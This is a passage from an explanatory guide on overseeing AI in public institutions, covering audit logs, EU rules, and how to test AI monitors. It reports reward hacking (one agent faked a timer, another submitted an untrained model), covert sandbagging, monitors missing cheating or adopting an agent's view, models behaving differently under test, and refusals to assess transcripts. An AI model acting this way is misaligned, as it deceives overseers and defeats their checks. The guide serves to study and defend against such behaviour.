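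Some information remains hidden even with the retention feature on. Suppose a report drafted this way includes the sentence "The subject made a threatening gesture." An auditor who wants to know who wrote that sentence compares the saved draft with the signed report.

If a sentence appears only in the signed report, a person almost certainly added it. The auditor can't see when they added it, or whether the officer wrote something else first, because the tool saves only the unedited original. If two people edited the report, comparing the original with the signed version won't show who made which changes.

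If the sentence is already in the first draft, the auditor turns to the recording. The officer may have described the gesture aloud at the scene, which would have given the tool a basis for the sentence. If nobody on the recording mentions a gesture, the sentence could have come from the AI or from the officer's notes. Officers can now speak or type details before generating a draft, and the tool works them into the text. The audit trail records that the officer added something, but Axon does not store the words, so the auditor again cannot answer EFF's original question from the log.

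This also makes the legal definition of a first draft hard to apply, since a text that includes an officer's notes is not clearly the product of AI alone. An agency could avoid the problem by requiring officers to save their notes elsewhere, or by turning off the option to add details, which would make its drafts less complete.

A large difference between the two texts does not prove that the officer corrected anything important, because an agency can require officers to change a minimum share of the words. Officers can also ask for a shorter or longer version before accepting a draft, and the guide does not explain whether the tool then keeps each version or only one. The guide's list of audit entries also omits the version of the underlying model, so an auditor who found the same mistake in 40 first drafts could not tell from that list whether one faulty update had caused it.

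In one configuration, an agency can choose to delete each draft when it deletes the associated recordings. If the agency keeps reports longer than recordings, the draft will be deleted while the report is still on file, which California's law forbids. Axon advises agencies whose policies require longer retention to leave this option off. The tool then keeps the drafts indefinitely.

### The European rules and their dates

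Unlike California's law, which covers one kind of document, the European Union's AI Act covers a long list of "high-risk" uses, including systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. But the Act gives much less detail about what the log must contain.

The basic duty comes from *Article 12* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it once it is on the market, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each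 use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

For a benefits system, the Act leaves the supplier to work out what to log from the three purposes, all of which concern the behaviour of the system as a whole. The supplier could plausibly argue that a log of errors, updates and refusal rates meets them, but that log would not help an appeal officer reconstruct the cleaner's case.

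Two other articles deal with keeping the logs. Article 19, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or market them under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers, the organisations that use them. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The contract with the supplier is important because the duty covers only logs under the organisation's control. If the assistant runs on the supplier's computers, the benefits agency may control very little of the log, as the police in Frederick discovered with Draft One.

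These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the text of all three articles alone. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits decisions
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices
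- 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use before the relevant start date, unless a significant change to their design brings them under the rules sooner

The last date could matter most to overseers of government. If the benefits agency installs its assistant in January 2027 and the supplier never significantly changes the design, the Act will not require logs until August 2030, although national law on public records may require them sooner. Private organisations with older systems have no deadline unless the design changes significantly.

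### Standards for logging

Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Two logging standards are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how AI systems should log events, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and connects it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. A standards catalogue gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, less than six months before the first duties apply.

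ISO/IEC's draft for public comment, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sorts the events that should trigger a log entry into three groups. The first comes from operation and includes software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes. The second comes from automated monitoring, which might detect an attack, unwanted bias, or a gradual change in the model's behaviour. The third comes from human oversight. Separate clauses cover the information each entry must or should include, storage, and third-party access.

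Many of these triggers would not respond to the cleaner's refusal, because the software worked as the agency had configured it, without error or attack, and the payslip it received was ordinary. The triggers for a user's request and its outcome are the ones likely to capture her case, so an overseer reading an agency's logging plan should check that the agency has not treated them as optional.

The introduction to ISO/IEC's draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that this may change later. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. The first few appeals against the assistant's decisions would be a good time for the benefits agency to do this, because each question that the appeal officer can't answer from the log points to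 a missing field.

### What logging costs

Storage is the least serious drawback of logging for a system like this one. A ten-minute phone call takes up about 5 megabytes as compressed audio, so recordings of 100,000 calls a month would take up roughly 500 gigabytes, or 6 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. The text of the drafts and the settings would add very little, so disk space is not a strong reason for an agency to discard written drafts. Video takes up far more space, and according to ISO/IEC's draft, logging also makes a system more complex and can slow it down.

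Privacy is a better reason to limit logs. A caller explaining why her income fell may mention an illness or a divorce, and the log then holds a second copy of the most sensitive parts of her file. Records made for accountability can also be used for other purposes. The California committee observed that police adopted body-worn cameras to make officers more accountable, but that the cameras have increasingly become tools for wider surveillance. Logs also record what staff do, and a manager could use the approval times in the sample entry to push them to work faster.

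The agency can reduce the problem by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. The history of settings, instructions and model versions need not contain anything about claimants, so the agency can keep it for decades. It should keep the draft, the edits and the officer's name for as long as it keeps the decision, as California does with police reports. It could delete call recordings, the most intrusive part, once the time for an appeal has passed. It could then no longer check whether the transcript was accurate, but that may be acceptable for old cases that nobody has disputed.

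The EU AI Act's six-month minimum is too short for most oversight of this kind. If the agency deleted its logs after six months, an inspector who came every three years, as VA OIG does, would find records for only the last sixth of that period. The Act also calls for a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, and an agency that takes this seriously will keep logs longer, but six months is easier to write into a contract.

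Axon's concern about disclosure is also legitimate. A police force that keeps first drafts has to find them, remove private details and hand them over when a court requires it. Defence lawyers may use a harmless transcription error in a draft to cast doubt on a sound report. California's law offers some protection by providing that a draft is not the officer's statement. The disclosure work remains, but much of it exists because the drafts contain something a defendant would want to know. If a force avoids that work by keeping no drafts, the defendant loses that information.

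Finally, a complete log is far too large to read. The agency's recordings would run to nearly 17,000 hours a month, enough to keep about 100 people listening full-time. The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. The full log of one agent's run, its *transcript*, includes every action and its result, and may include the agent's written reasoning. Overseers will mostly search logs or have other software search them, so each entry needs consistent fields for dates, versions and settings. If a payslip's age appears only in the text of a transcript, overseers can't easily find the refusals that relied on a payslip more than 30 days old.

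### Who can change the log

A log is useful as evidence only if the system it describes cannot alter it. The benefits agency's assistant and the monitor that checks it should be able to trigger new entries but not edit or delete old ones. Even without deliberate tampering, a fault that corrupted both the decisions and the log would leave an investigator with nothing reliable to compare.

People need similar limits, because the head of claims policy who raised the payslip limit on 2 March has an interest in how that entry reads if the change turns out badly. Administrators must be able to change settings and sometimes delete records, for instance when a court orders an agency to erase a case, but each of these acts should create its own log entry. According to Axon's guide, Draft One's audit trail records when someone downloads or deletes a retained draft and when an administrator changes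 the retention settings. An auditor may not be able to recover what a police force deleted, but can see that it deleted something and ask why.

The draft standards address the same concern. The European one has a clause on protecting logs, and the international one includes monitoring the logging component for anomalies. Neither can help much if a single company runs both the AI system and the log, and its customer has no other copy. The benefits agency could send each day's entries to a separate body, such as the public auditor. If the entries are too private to share, it could send a digital fingerprint instead, which is a short code calculated from them. If anyone later changed even one character of the entries, the code would no longer match.

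## Testing an AI monitor before relying on it

Overseers who cannot listen to 17,000 hours of calls a month will have software search the logs for them, so they need to know how often the software is right. The supplier's own figures are a poor guide, because a monitor that works well on one institution's cases may work badly on another's. The benefits agency should test the monitor on its own cases, and do so before it gives up its old checks. The procedure has six steps:

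1. Define what counts as a problem.
2. Have people label a set of cases as problems or as sound.
3. Add *seeded cases*, which are known problems hidden among ordinary cases.
4. Measure the monitor's *detection rate*, the share of real problems it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of sound cases it wrongly flags.
5. Run the monitor beside the old method and compare the results.
6. Repeat the test after every change of model.

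### Deciding what counts as a problem

Reviewers could disagree about whether refusing the cleaner's claim was a bad decision. One could call it sound because the assistant applied the agency's settings correctly to the payslip it had. Another, who had read the transcript of her call, could call it wrong. Unless the agency defines a bad decision beforehand, the test results will depend partly on which reviewer gets which file. A workable definition might be a decision that the law does not support, given everything the claimant told or sent the agency. Under that definition the refusal is an error, and reviewers have to read the transcript to find it.

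Definitions that depend on intention are harder to apply. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on testing monitors of AI systems, points out that a wrong answer could be a deception or a mistake. A caseworker who approves a false claim may also be either dishonest or mistaken. It is usually easier to label what happened, such as "someone changed the record after approval", and leave the motive to an investigator.

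The agency must also decide what the monitor can read. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested monitors on AI agents that had either cheated at a task or honestly failed it, and varied the evidence provided. The most limited version included only the task and the agent's final report. A fuller version added the complete log of actions and results, and the fullest also pointed out changes that nearly gave the answer away. The more capable monitor was better at telling cheating from honest failure. The agency could copy this design by having its monitor score the same files with and without the call transcripts. If the transcripts barely raise the detection rate, the monitor is probably making little use of what claimants say.

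### Building the test set

Natural errors are too rare to fill a test set. If one decision in 200 is wrong, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random files to find 100 errors. Seeding errors is much quicker, because a reviewer can take a sound refusal and add a remark to the transcript, such as a mention of reduced hours, that makes the refusal wrong. Decisions that a tribunal has overturned are also useful, but they come only from people who appealed.

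Even 100 seeded cases give only a rough estimate of a monitor's detection rate. If the monitor catches 80 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 87 percent. If it catches 320 of 400, the range narrows to between 76 and 84 percent.

The sound cases need to resemble the bad ones. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting cheating by AI agents, matched clean runs with cheating runs, preferably from the same task and model. Without such matching, a monitor can score well by detecting an irrelevant difference. For example, if most of the agency's seeded errors involve part-time workers and most of its sound files do not, a monitor that flags part-time workers will score highly.

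### What tests on AI agents have found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun using AI monitors to check whether models were cheating in its evaluations. It had no labelled examples to test the monitors on, so it created *MALT* (2025), a set of 10,919 transcripts of agents built on 21 models, working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts for signs of misbehaviour.

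METR was mainly interested in two kinds of behavior. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score by evading a task's rules instead of doing the task. One agent, asked to make a training program run faster, skipped the training and submitted the untrained model as its result. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill.

METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking but none of severe sandbagging. It therefore created sandbagging examples by instructing Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught. A second model then edited Claude's written reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction. As is usual with seeded cases, many of these transcripts are more obvious than real sandbagging would be.

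Each monitor gave every transcript a score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-positive rate of about 5 percent during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87 percent of the reward hacking and 78 percent of the sandbagging.

Those averages include some strange failures. An agent that had to make a piece of code run faster instead altered the clock so that the elapsed time looked a thousand times shorter, and described the trick in a code comment. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the run 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. The monitors also rarely used the middle of the scale. An overseer can normally catch more problems by lowering the score that triggers an alert, but this achieves little if the missed cases scored 0.

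Hiding the agents' written reasoning from the monitors had little effect on how well they detected reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. It made them worse at detecting sandbagging, because an agent that fails on purpose can produce the same output as one that tries and fails. METR warns that real sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript.

METR based these results only on transcripts that people had reviewed. It presumed that the other 8,229 were sound and estimated that about 6 percent of those labels were wrong. Mislabeling at that rate can seriously distort a test. Suppose a monitor has a true detection rate of 80 percent and a true false-positive rate of 5 percent, and 6 percent of the supposedly sound cases are really problems. The monitor will correctly flag most of those problems, but the test will count those flags as false alarms. The measured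 false-positive rate will be 9.5 percent, nearly double the true one.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's test with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging. A year of progress in AI had eliminated most of the misses on reward hacking but hardly changed the result on sandbagging. This fits METR's suspicion that the output often contains no evidence of sandbagging for even a better monitor to find.

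Some of the improvement may instead have come from the newer models being trained on METR's transcripts, about two-thirds of which it had published in 2025. METR held back the rest partly to guard against this. The benefits agency should likewise keep its test cases from the supplier, or the monitor may do better on the test than on new files.

Two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to assess the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An agency could have the same problem if its supplier switched to a model that refused to assess certain files, perhaps those describing violence or abuse. The agency should count those files as unexamined, because if the software recorded each refusal as "no alert", the agency would believe that it had checked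 them.

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They conclude that the monitors they tested can't feasibly catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Applying similar error rates to the benefits agency supports the first conclusion but complicates the second.

### What the error rates mean at the agency

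Suppose the agency's monitor has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. These figures come from tests on AI agents and serve only as an illustration, since a monitor might do much better or worse on benefits decisions. In a month with 100,000 decisions, of which 500 are bad, the monitor produces these results:

| | Bad decisions | Sound decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
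| Flagged | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,525 | 94,625 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only about 7 percent of the alerts are real (400 out of 5,375). The monitor catches 80 percent of the bad decisions, but there are only 500 of them, and even a 5 percent false-positive rate produces 4,975 false alerts across 99,500 sound decisions. Any monitor that looks for something rare has this problem.

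The monitor is still a great help. Reviewers find one bad decision in roughly every 13 alerts, compared with one in every 200 files picked at random. But the agency may not have enough staff to check all 5,375 alerts properly.

The 100 missed decisions may also all contain the same type of error. If 100 of the 500 errors are like the cleaner's, where the only sign of the error is a remark on the phone, the monitor could miss all of them and still score 80 percent by catching the rest. The agency should therefore measure the detection rate separately for each type of error, which means seeding enough cases of each.

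### Estimating how common a problem is

The agency cannot use the share of flagged files as its error rate, because most of the flags are false. But if it knows how often the monitor goes wrong, it can correct for this. The flagged share consists of the bad decisions that the monitor catches and the sound ones that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = (error rate × detection rate) + ((1 − error rate) × false-positive rate)

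Rearranging this gives the error rate:

error rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The monitor flagged 5,375 of 100,000 files, so the flagged share is 0.05375:

(0.05375 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.005

This is 0.5 percent, or 500 bad decisions, which is the correct total. The agency has estimated it without knowing which of its alerts are real.

But the calculation depends heavily on the false-positive rate. Suppose the agency's test put that rate at 5 percent when it is really 4.5 percent. The monitor then flags the same 400 bad decisions but only about 4,478 sound ones, and the flagged share is 0.04878. The agency, which still believes in the 5 percent, calculates:

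(0.04878 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ −0.0016

The estimated error rate is now minus 0.16 percent, which is impossible, so the agency can tell that something is wrong. But if the true false-positive rate were 5.5 percent, the formula would give an error rate of about 1.2 percent, more than twice the real figure, and nobody would have an obvious reason to doubt it.

Measuring the false-positive rate more precisely takes a lot of work. To estimate a rate of about 5 percent to within half a percentage point, the agency needs roughly 7,300 files that people have confirmed as sound. To estimate it to within a tenth of a point, the agency needs more than 180,000, which is more than it decides in a month. The quality team's old random sample of 1,000 files gives a better estimate of the total than the correction does with 7,300 labelled files, but the agency can reuse the labelled files every month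 until something changes.

The correction works well for common problems. If 20 percent of decisions were bad, the same half-point mistake about the false-positive rate would give an estimate of 19.5 percent, close enough for most purposes. Hall and Thompson's advice to use monitors for estimating frequency is therefore sound when the behaviour is fairly common, but an agency with one bad decision in 200 should rely on random sampling to estimate the total.

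Monitors can also show whether a rare problem is becoming more or less common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied AI judges to 8,600 real transcripts of AI agents that write software, partly to track whether misbehaviour was rising or falling. A constant false-positive rate does little harm to such a comparison because it affects every month alike. If the agency's bad decisions doubled from 500 to 1,000, the monitor would raise about 375 more alerts, while chance would rarely change the total by more than about 200 from one month to the next. However, a software update that raised the false-positive rate by only 0.4 percentage points would produce nearly the same increase. An overseer who sees a sudden jump in alerts should check whether the monitor has changed before looking for a problem in the decisions.

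### Running the monitor beside the old method

Seeded cases cannot include the kinds of error that nobody at the agency has thought of. To test the monitor on those, the agency can have it score every file for six months while the quality team keeps reading its random 1,000 files a month without seeing the scores. The team will read 6,000 files and find about 30 real errors, if it catches them all. That is too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, but enough to show whether the monitor does far worse on real errors than on seeded ones.

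When the monitor and the team disagree about a file, a third person should decide without knowing which of them flagged it. If the agency assumes the team is always right, the monitor can never appear better than the method it is replacing.

KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, ran a similar comparison in 2026. It used more than 100 AI agents to audit the financial statements of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British listed companies, while its accountants carried out the ordinary audit. According to *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026), KPMG built the system in four months. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings.

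Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said the agents' work aligned with the normal audit "in most cases" (Ingham, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250 pilot*, 2026). In some areas their work went deeper than the accountants' and their questions were better. Burnet also stressed that AI can test all of a company's data, where auditors previously took samples. This is a real gain for the same reasons as with the benefits agency's monitor.

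People still did much of the work. Kobie (2026), in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, writes that staff told the agents what to do, supplied information from previous audits where necessary, checked the work throughout and signed off the results. Umesh adds that an auditor had to step in when one agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. Burnet said the trial had strengthened her view that audits need human judgement. She also said the system could not yet handle thousands of audits. KPMG plans to try it on up to 20 larger audits before considering wider use.

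The press coverage relies on KPMG, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. In its description of the test, KPMG doesn't put a number on "most cases" or explain who was right when the agents and the accountants disagreed. The share of serious errors the agents would detect is also unknown. A system that approved everything would also have agreed with the ordinary audit if the company's accounts contained no serious errors. If there was one, both audits may have missed it, particularly since the agents had material from earlier audits and guidance from KPMG's staff.

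A stronger trial would put known errors into a copy of the accounts, hide them from both teams and have someone outside the firm count how many each team found. The firm could also run the agents on old audits of companies that later had to correct their accounts. The errors in those accounts are already public, although the model's training data might include them.

### Whether audit firms measure the effect of their tools

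The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), looked at how the six largest audit firms tested their automated tools, only some of which used AI, in its *Thematic Review* (2025). All six tested their tools before release to make sure the output was reliable. None formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. Where firms tracked a tool's use, they mainly wanted to know how many audit teams were using it, typically for licensing.

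The firms therefore had evidence that their tools worked as designed, but not that auditors who used them caught more errors. That is harder to measure, because a serious error in a company's accounts may not be discovered for years, if ever. Testing with seeded cases, which contain known errors, would avoid the wait. The FRC's evidence dates from 2024, when the firms used generative AI only for things like chatbots, and the FRC acknowledges that their practices may have changed since.

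FRC found that most of the firms formally recertified a tool only after a change or update, and usually relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice that recertification was due. One firm required recertification at least every three years even if nothing had changed. Neither arrangement would work well for the benefits agency if its supplier could replace the model without telling anyone. The agency's contract should require notice of changes, and the agency could also run the same few hundred test cases every week. A sudden shift in the scores would reveal an unannounced update.

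The agency should test the whole system as well as its parts. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that a small error in one component can grow as other components process it, and that information can become distorted as it passes between them even when each one works as it should. In its example, a tool assesses a company's controls one at a time and then combines the results. If nobody prompts the tool to look for weaknesses that several controls share, it may overstate how well they work together. Testing KPMG's hundred agents individually would therefore not show how good an audit they produce together.

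In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), which announced the guidance, the FRC says it was not responding to identified quality deficiencies. This is only weak reassurance, since a year earlier the FRC had found that the firms were not measuring their tools' effect on quality. According to DataSnipper, a supplier of audit software, the FRC's own inspections of audit files run about a year behind and had not caught up with the use of AI. DataSnipper also reported that the FRC planned to review generative AI at the eight largest firms later in 2026.

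### Whether a model is lenient towards its own family

The agency might build its assistant and its monitor on the same company's models, perhaps because one contract is cheaper than two. The monitor might then favour text that resembles its own, a bias researchers call self-preference. Hall and Thompson raise this as an open question and say they are beginning to work on it.

METR's results offer some evidence on whether monitors are lenient toward models from their own family, but they don't settle the question. Telling a monitor which model had produced a transcript made no difference to how well it detected sandbagging. But a monitor might recognise a familiar style without a label, and METR did not set out to compare how monitors judged their own family and others. Monitors based on Claude did rather poorly in its tests, and the deliberately sandbagged transcripts all came from a Claude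 model, so leniency could be one explanation. METR suggests instead that the prompt it gave every monitor may not have suited Claude.

METR had a related problem in 2026, when it used AI to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a passage that Hall and Thompson quote, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI made both the reviewer and the agents, but without a comparison it is unclear whether another company's model would have been more sceptical.

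The agency can run that comparison itself. It asks models from two suppliers, A and B, to draft decisions on the same claims, collects the drafts that contain errors and has a monitor from each supplier check all of them. Suppose A's monitor catches 70 percent of the errors in A's drafts and 85 percent of those in B's. The gap might only mean that A's errors are harder to spot. But if B's monitor catches 85 percent of the errors in both sets, A's monitor has a weakness with A's drafts, and the agency should not use it to check A's model.

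The agency could not tell from this test whether the weakness came from favouritism or from shared ignorance, but the remedy is the same. The test would also miss a mistake that both suppliers' models make, or one that the agency builds into everything it buys. If the agency gives the monitor the same 60-day limit on payslips as the assistant, the monitor will find nothing wrong with the decision to refuse the cleaner, whichever supplier made the monitor.

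### Why a good result may not last

A monitor can also get worse at its job without changing, because the systems it watches change. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations and reviewed the research literature for *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They identified more than twenty ways current methods of overseeing AI could weaken.

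Their main concern is that these methods depend on features of today's models that future models may not have. Many models reason in text that people can read, and Taylor and colleagues consider this reasoning the most informative evidence for a monitor. Future models may do more of their reasoning, or keep their memories, in numerical forms that people cannot read. A monitor would then have to judge a model by its actions alone, which works when a harmful action is obvious but not when it resembles an ordinary one. METR's experiment showed a small version of this problem, as its monitors detected less sandbagging when they could not see the reasoning.

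Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them, and Taylor and colleagues report that this already threatens some audits. The benefits agency's test claims therefore need to look real. If every invented claimant has a new file with no history, an assistant might learn to treat such files with special care, and the agency would overestimate how well the assistant handles real claimants.

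The report predicts that oversight will probably weaken unless people act, but describes each individual pathway as uncertain. The experts also disagreed on important points, including whether models that reason outside text will become dominant. Newer methods that examine a model's internal workings could make up for some of this loss, although Taylor and colleagues think the more advanced ones are not yet ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

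The agency should retest the monitor whenever the monitor or the assistant changes. A new assistant may make fewer mistakes of the kinds in the old test set and more of some other kind, so the agency will need to add test cases based on the errors its reviewers find in the random sample.

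## Checking reports that AI has written or summarised

Overseers learn most of what a monitor or an inspection finds by reading a report, and AI may have written that too. Suppose inspectors visit the benefits agency a few months after it installs the assistant. They collect 400 records, including case files, call transcripts, interviews and complaints, and an AI tool drafts an 80-page report from them. The draft could consist almost entirely of true sentences and still give the agency's board a false picture. These five lines from the invented report each mislead in a different way:

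| Fault | Line in the report | What the inspectors' records show |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "In each of the 60 refusals examined, the payslip on file showed income above the limit." | In 20 of those cases, the claimant had explained on the phone that their pay had since dropped |
| Overgeneralisation | "Claimants find the phone assistant easy to use." | At one office, 41 of the 50 claimants who returned a questionnaire found it easy |
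| Invented source | "The 60-day limit follows the public auditor's 2024 guidance on proof of income." | No such guidance exists |
| Smoothed evidence | "The 60-day limit has sped up decisions without affecting their quality." | Decisions are faster, but successful appeals rose at two offices and fell at one |
| Buried finding | "Officers approved 38 percent of refusals in under a minute." | The figure is correct, but it appears on page 71, in a paragraph about screen layout |

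The invented guidance is the easiest fault to catch, because anyone can look for the document and fail to find it. The line about payslips is much harder to question, because it is accurate, 60 files support it, and it gives no hint of the phone calls. Checking facts would not prevent the AI from burying the approval times, since they are correct. To guard against this, the inspectors could write down their most serious findings before they see the AI's draft, then check that each one appears in its summary.

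People make all these mistakes without AI, as NASA's managers found with the slides on *Columbia*. The case for using AI depends on how often it makes them and how much time it saves.

### Time saved and errors made

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In two eight-week trials on real asylum cases in 2024, 60 and then 45 decision-makers used the summaries, while a comparison group of 15 worked without them. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Decision-makers with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent.

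Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it and withdrew 9 percent for inaccurate or missing information. When reviewers later examined a sample of decisions, they found similar quality in both groups and attributed none of the faults to the tool. This is encouraging for the trial but weak evidence about ordinary use, because the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to cause a wrong decision. The 23 minutes also counts only the decision-makers' time, not the hours the specialists spent.

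Only 26 users replied to a survey after the first trial. Of these, 77 percent felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23 percent (about six people) were not fully confident in it. Some users saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the trial simple.

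According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Home Office had not put the summarising tool into operational use after the trials. The tool has still attracted legal criticism. EIN, an information service on immigration law, reports a barristers' opinion that it creates new text for the decision-maker to consider instead of only indexing what the applicant said. An overseer using an index has to go back to the transcript, but a busy one may treat a summary as a replacement for it.

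Social workers in the UK already use AI to transcribe and write up their meetings with people in their care. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, published a study of these tools in February 2026. Writing for the institute, Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that unreviewed errors could have serious consequences. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that social workers were enthusiastic and many said they saved time, but that the institute considered the evaluation of the tools "limited and light-touch".

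According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, some staff in the study spent an hour checking the AI's output, while others skimmed it in minutes and pasted it into the case system. Errors included suicidal thoughts that the person had never expressed. The study is better evidence that such errors happen than of how often they happen. They are especially hard to remove because, like a mistake in the VA doctor's note, they become part of the record that inspectors use to check later reports.

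### Conclusions that go further than the evidence

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee counted overgeneralisations in 4,900 summaries that ten AI models had written of papers from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity, so that "75 percent of patients" becomes "patients"; turning a past result into a present fact; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

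Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. In the AI summaries, the number was 19 for Claude 2, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Meta's LLaMA 3.3. Summaries that experts wrote for doctors were not significantly broader than the medical articles they summarised. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries.

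When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models to avoid inaccuracies, five of the six they tested this way drew broad conclusions more often. DeepSeek's total rose from 46 to 87. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total fell, from 31 to 24. An agency therefore can't assume, without testing, that a sensible-sounding instruction helps.

These models are now old, and the measure is strict. Changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" counts as broadening the conclusion even if later research has confirmed the broader version, because the study compared summaries only with their originals. But newer systems have a similar problem on a harder task. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations, which is close to what the inspectors' tool does. The paper calls a conclusion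 smoothed if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole supports only a weaker or narrower one.

The method used AI at each step. One agent searched the cited documents for passages that supported a conclusion, and another searched them for passages that limited or contradicted it. A third model, the judge, then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that it was materially misleading. The judge rated 23 to 32 percent of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 as materially misleading, depending on the set of questions. It gave the same rating to roughly half of the conclusions from two recent Claude models and to 85 to 93 percent of those from Gemini Deep Research. The exact rates are uncertain, because a person who scored some of the same conclusions agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

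The systems drew misleading conclusions partly because they had hardly read their sources. Luna opened 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, they relied on short search extracts, which often leave out qualifications. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and also told the models to match each conclusion to the strength of the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Either measure alone reduced the share much less. The inspectors should therefore give their tool complete records and have the log record which ones it opened.

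*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), however, cites research in which people preferred AI summaries to human ones and the AI summaries contained fewer invented statements. It cautions that an AI judge may favour its own style or whichever summary came first. The findings on invention are compatible with those on overgeneralisation, because a summary can contain no invented statements and still refer to 41 people at one office simply as "claimants".

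### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, another of the Big Four accounting firms, to review its system for penalising jobseekers who do not meet the conditions for their benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors that an outsider, a welfare academic, had found. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. It also cited a real article under the wrong title. According to the journalist, the report used this article to support a point about software design, although the article criticised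 overly restrictive welfare conditions. On 27 August the journalist found an invented quotation from a judge, attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had used AI late in the project to shorten a summary of that court case and complete the citations. They had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In its apology that October, Deloitte (2025) also accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors, and asked for the last instalment back. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, confirmed that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000.

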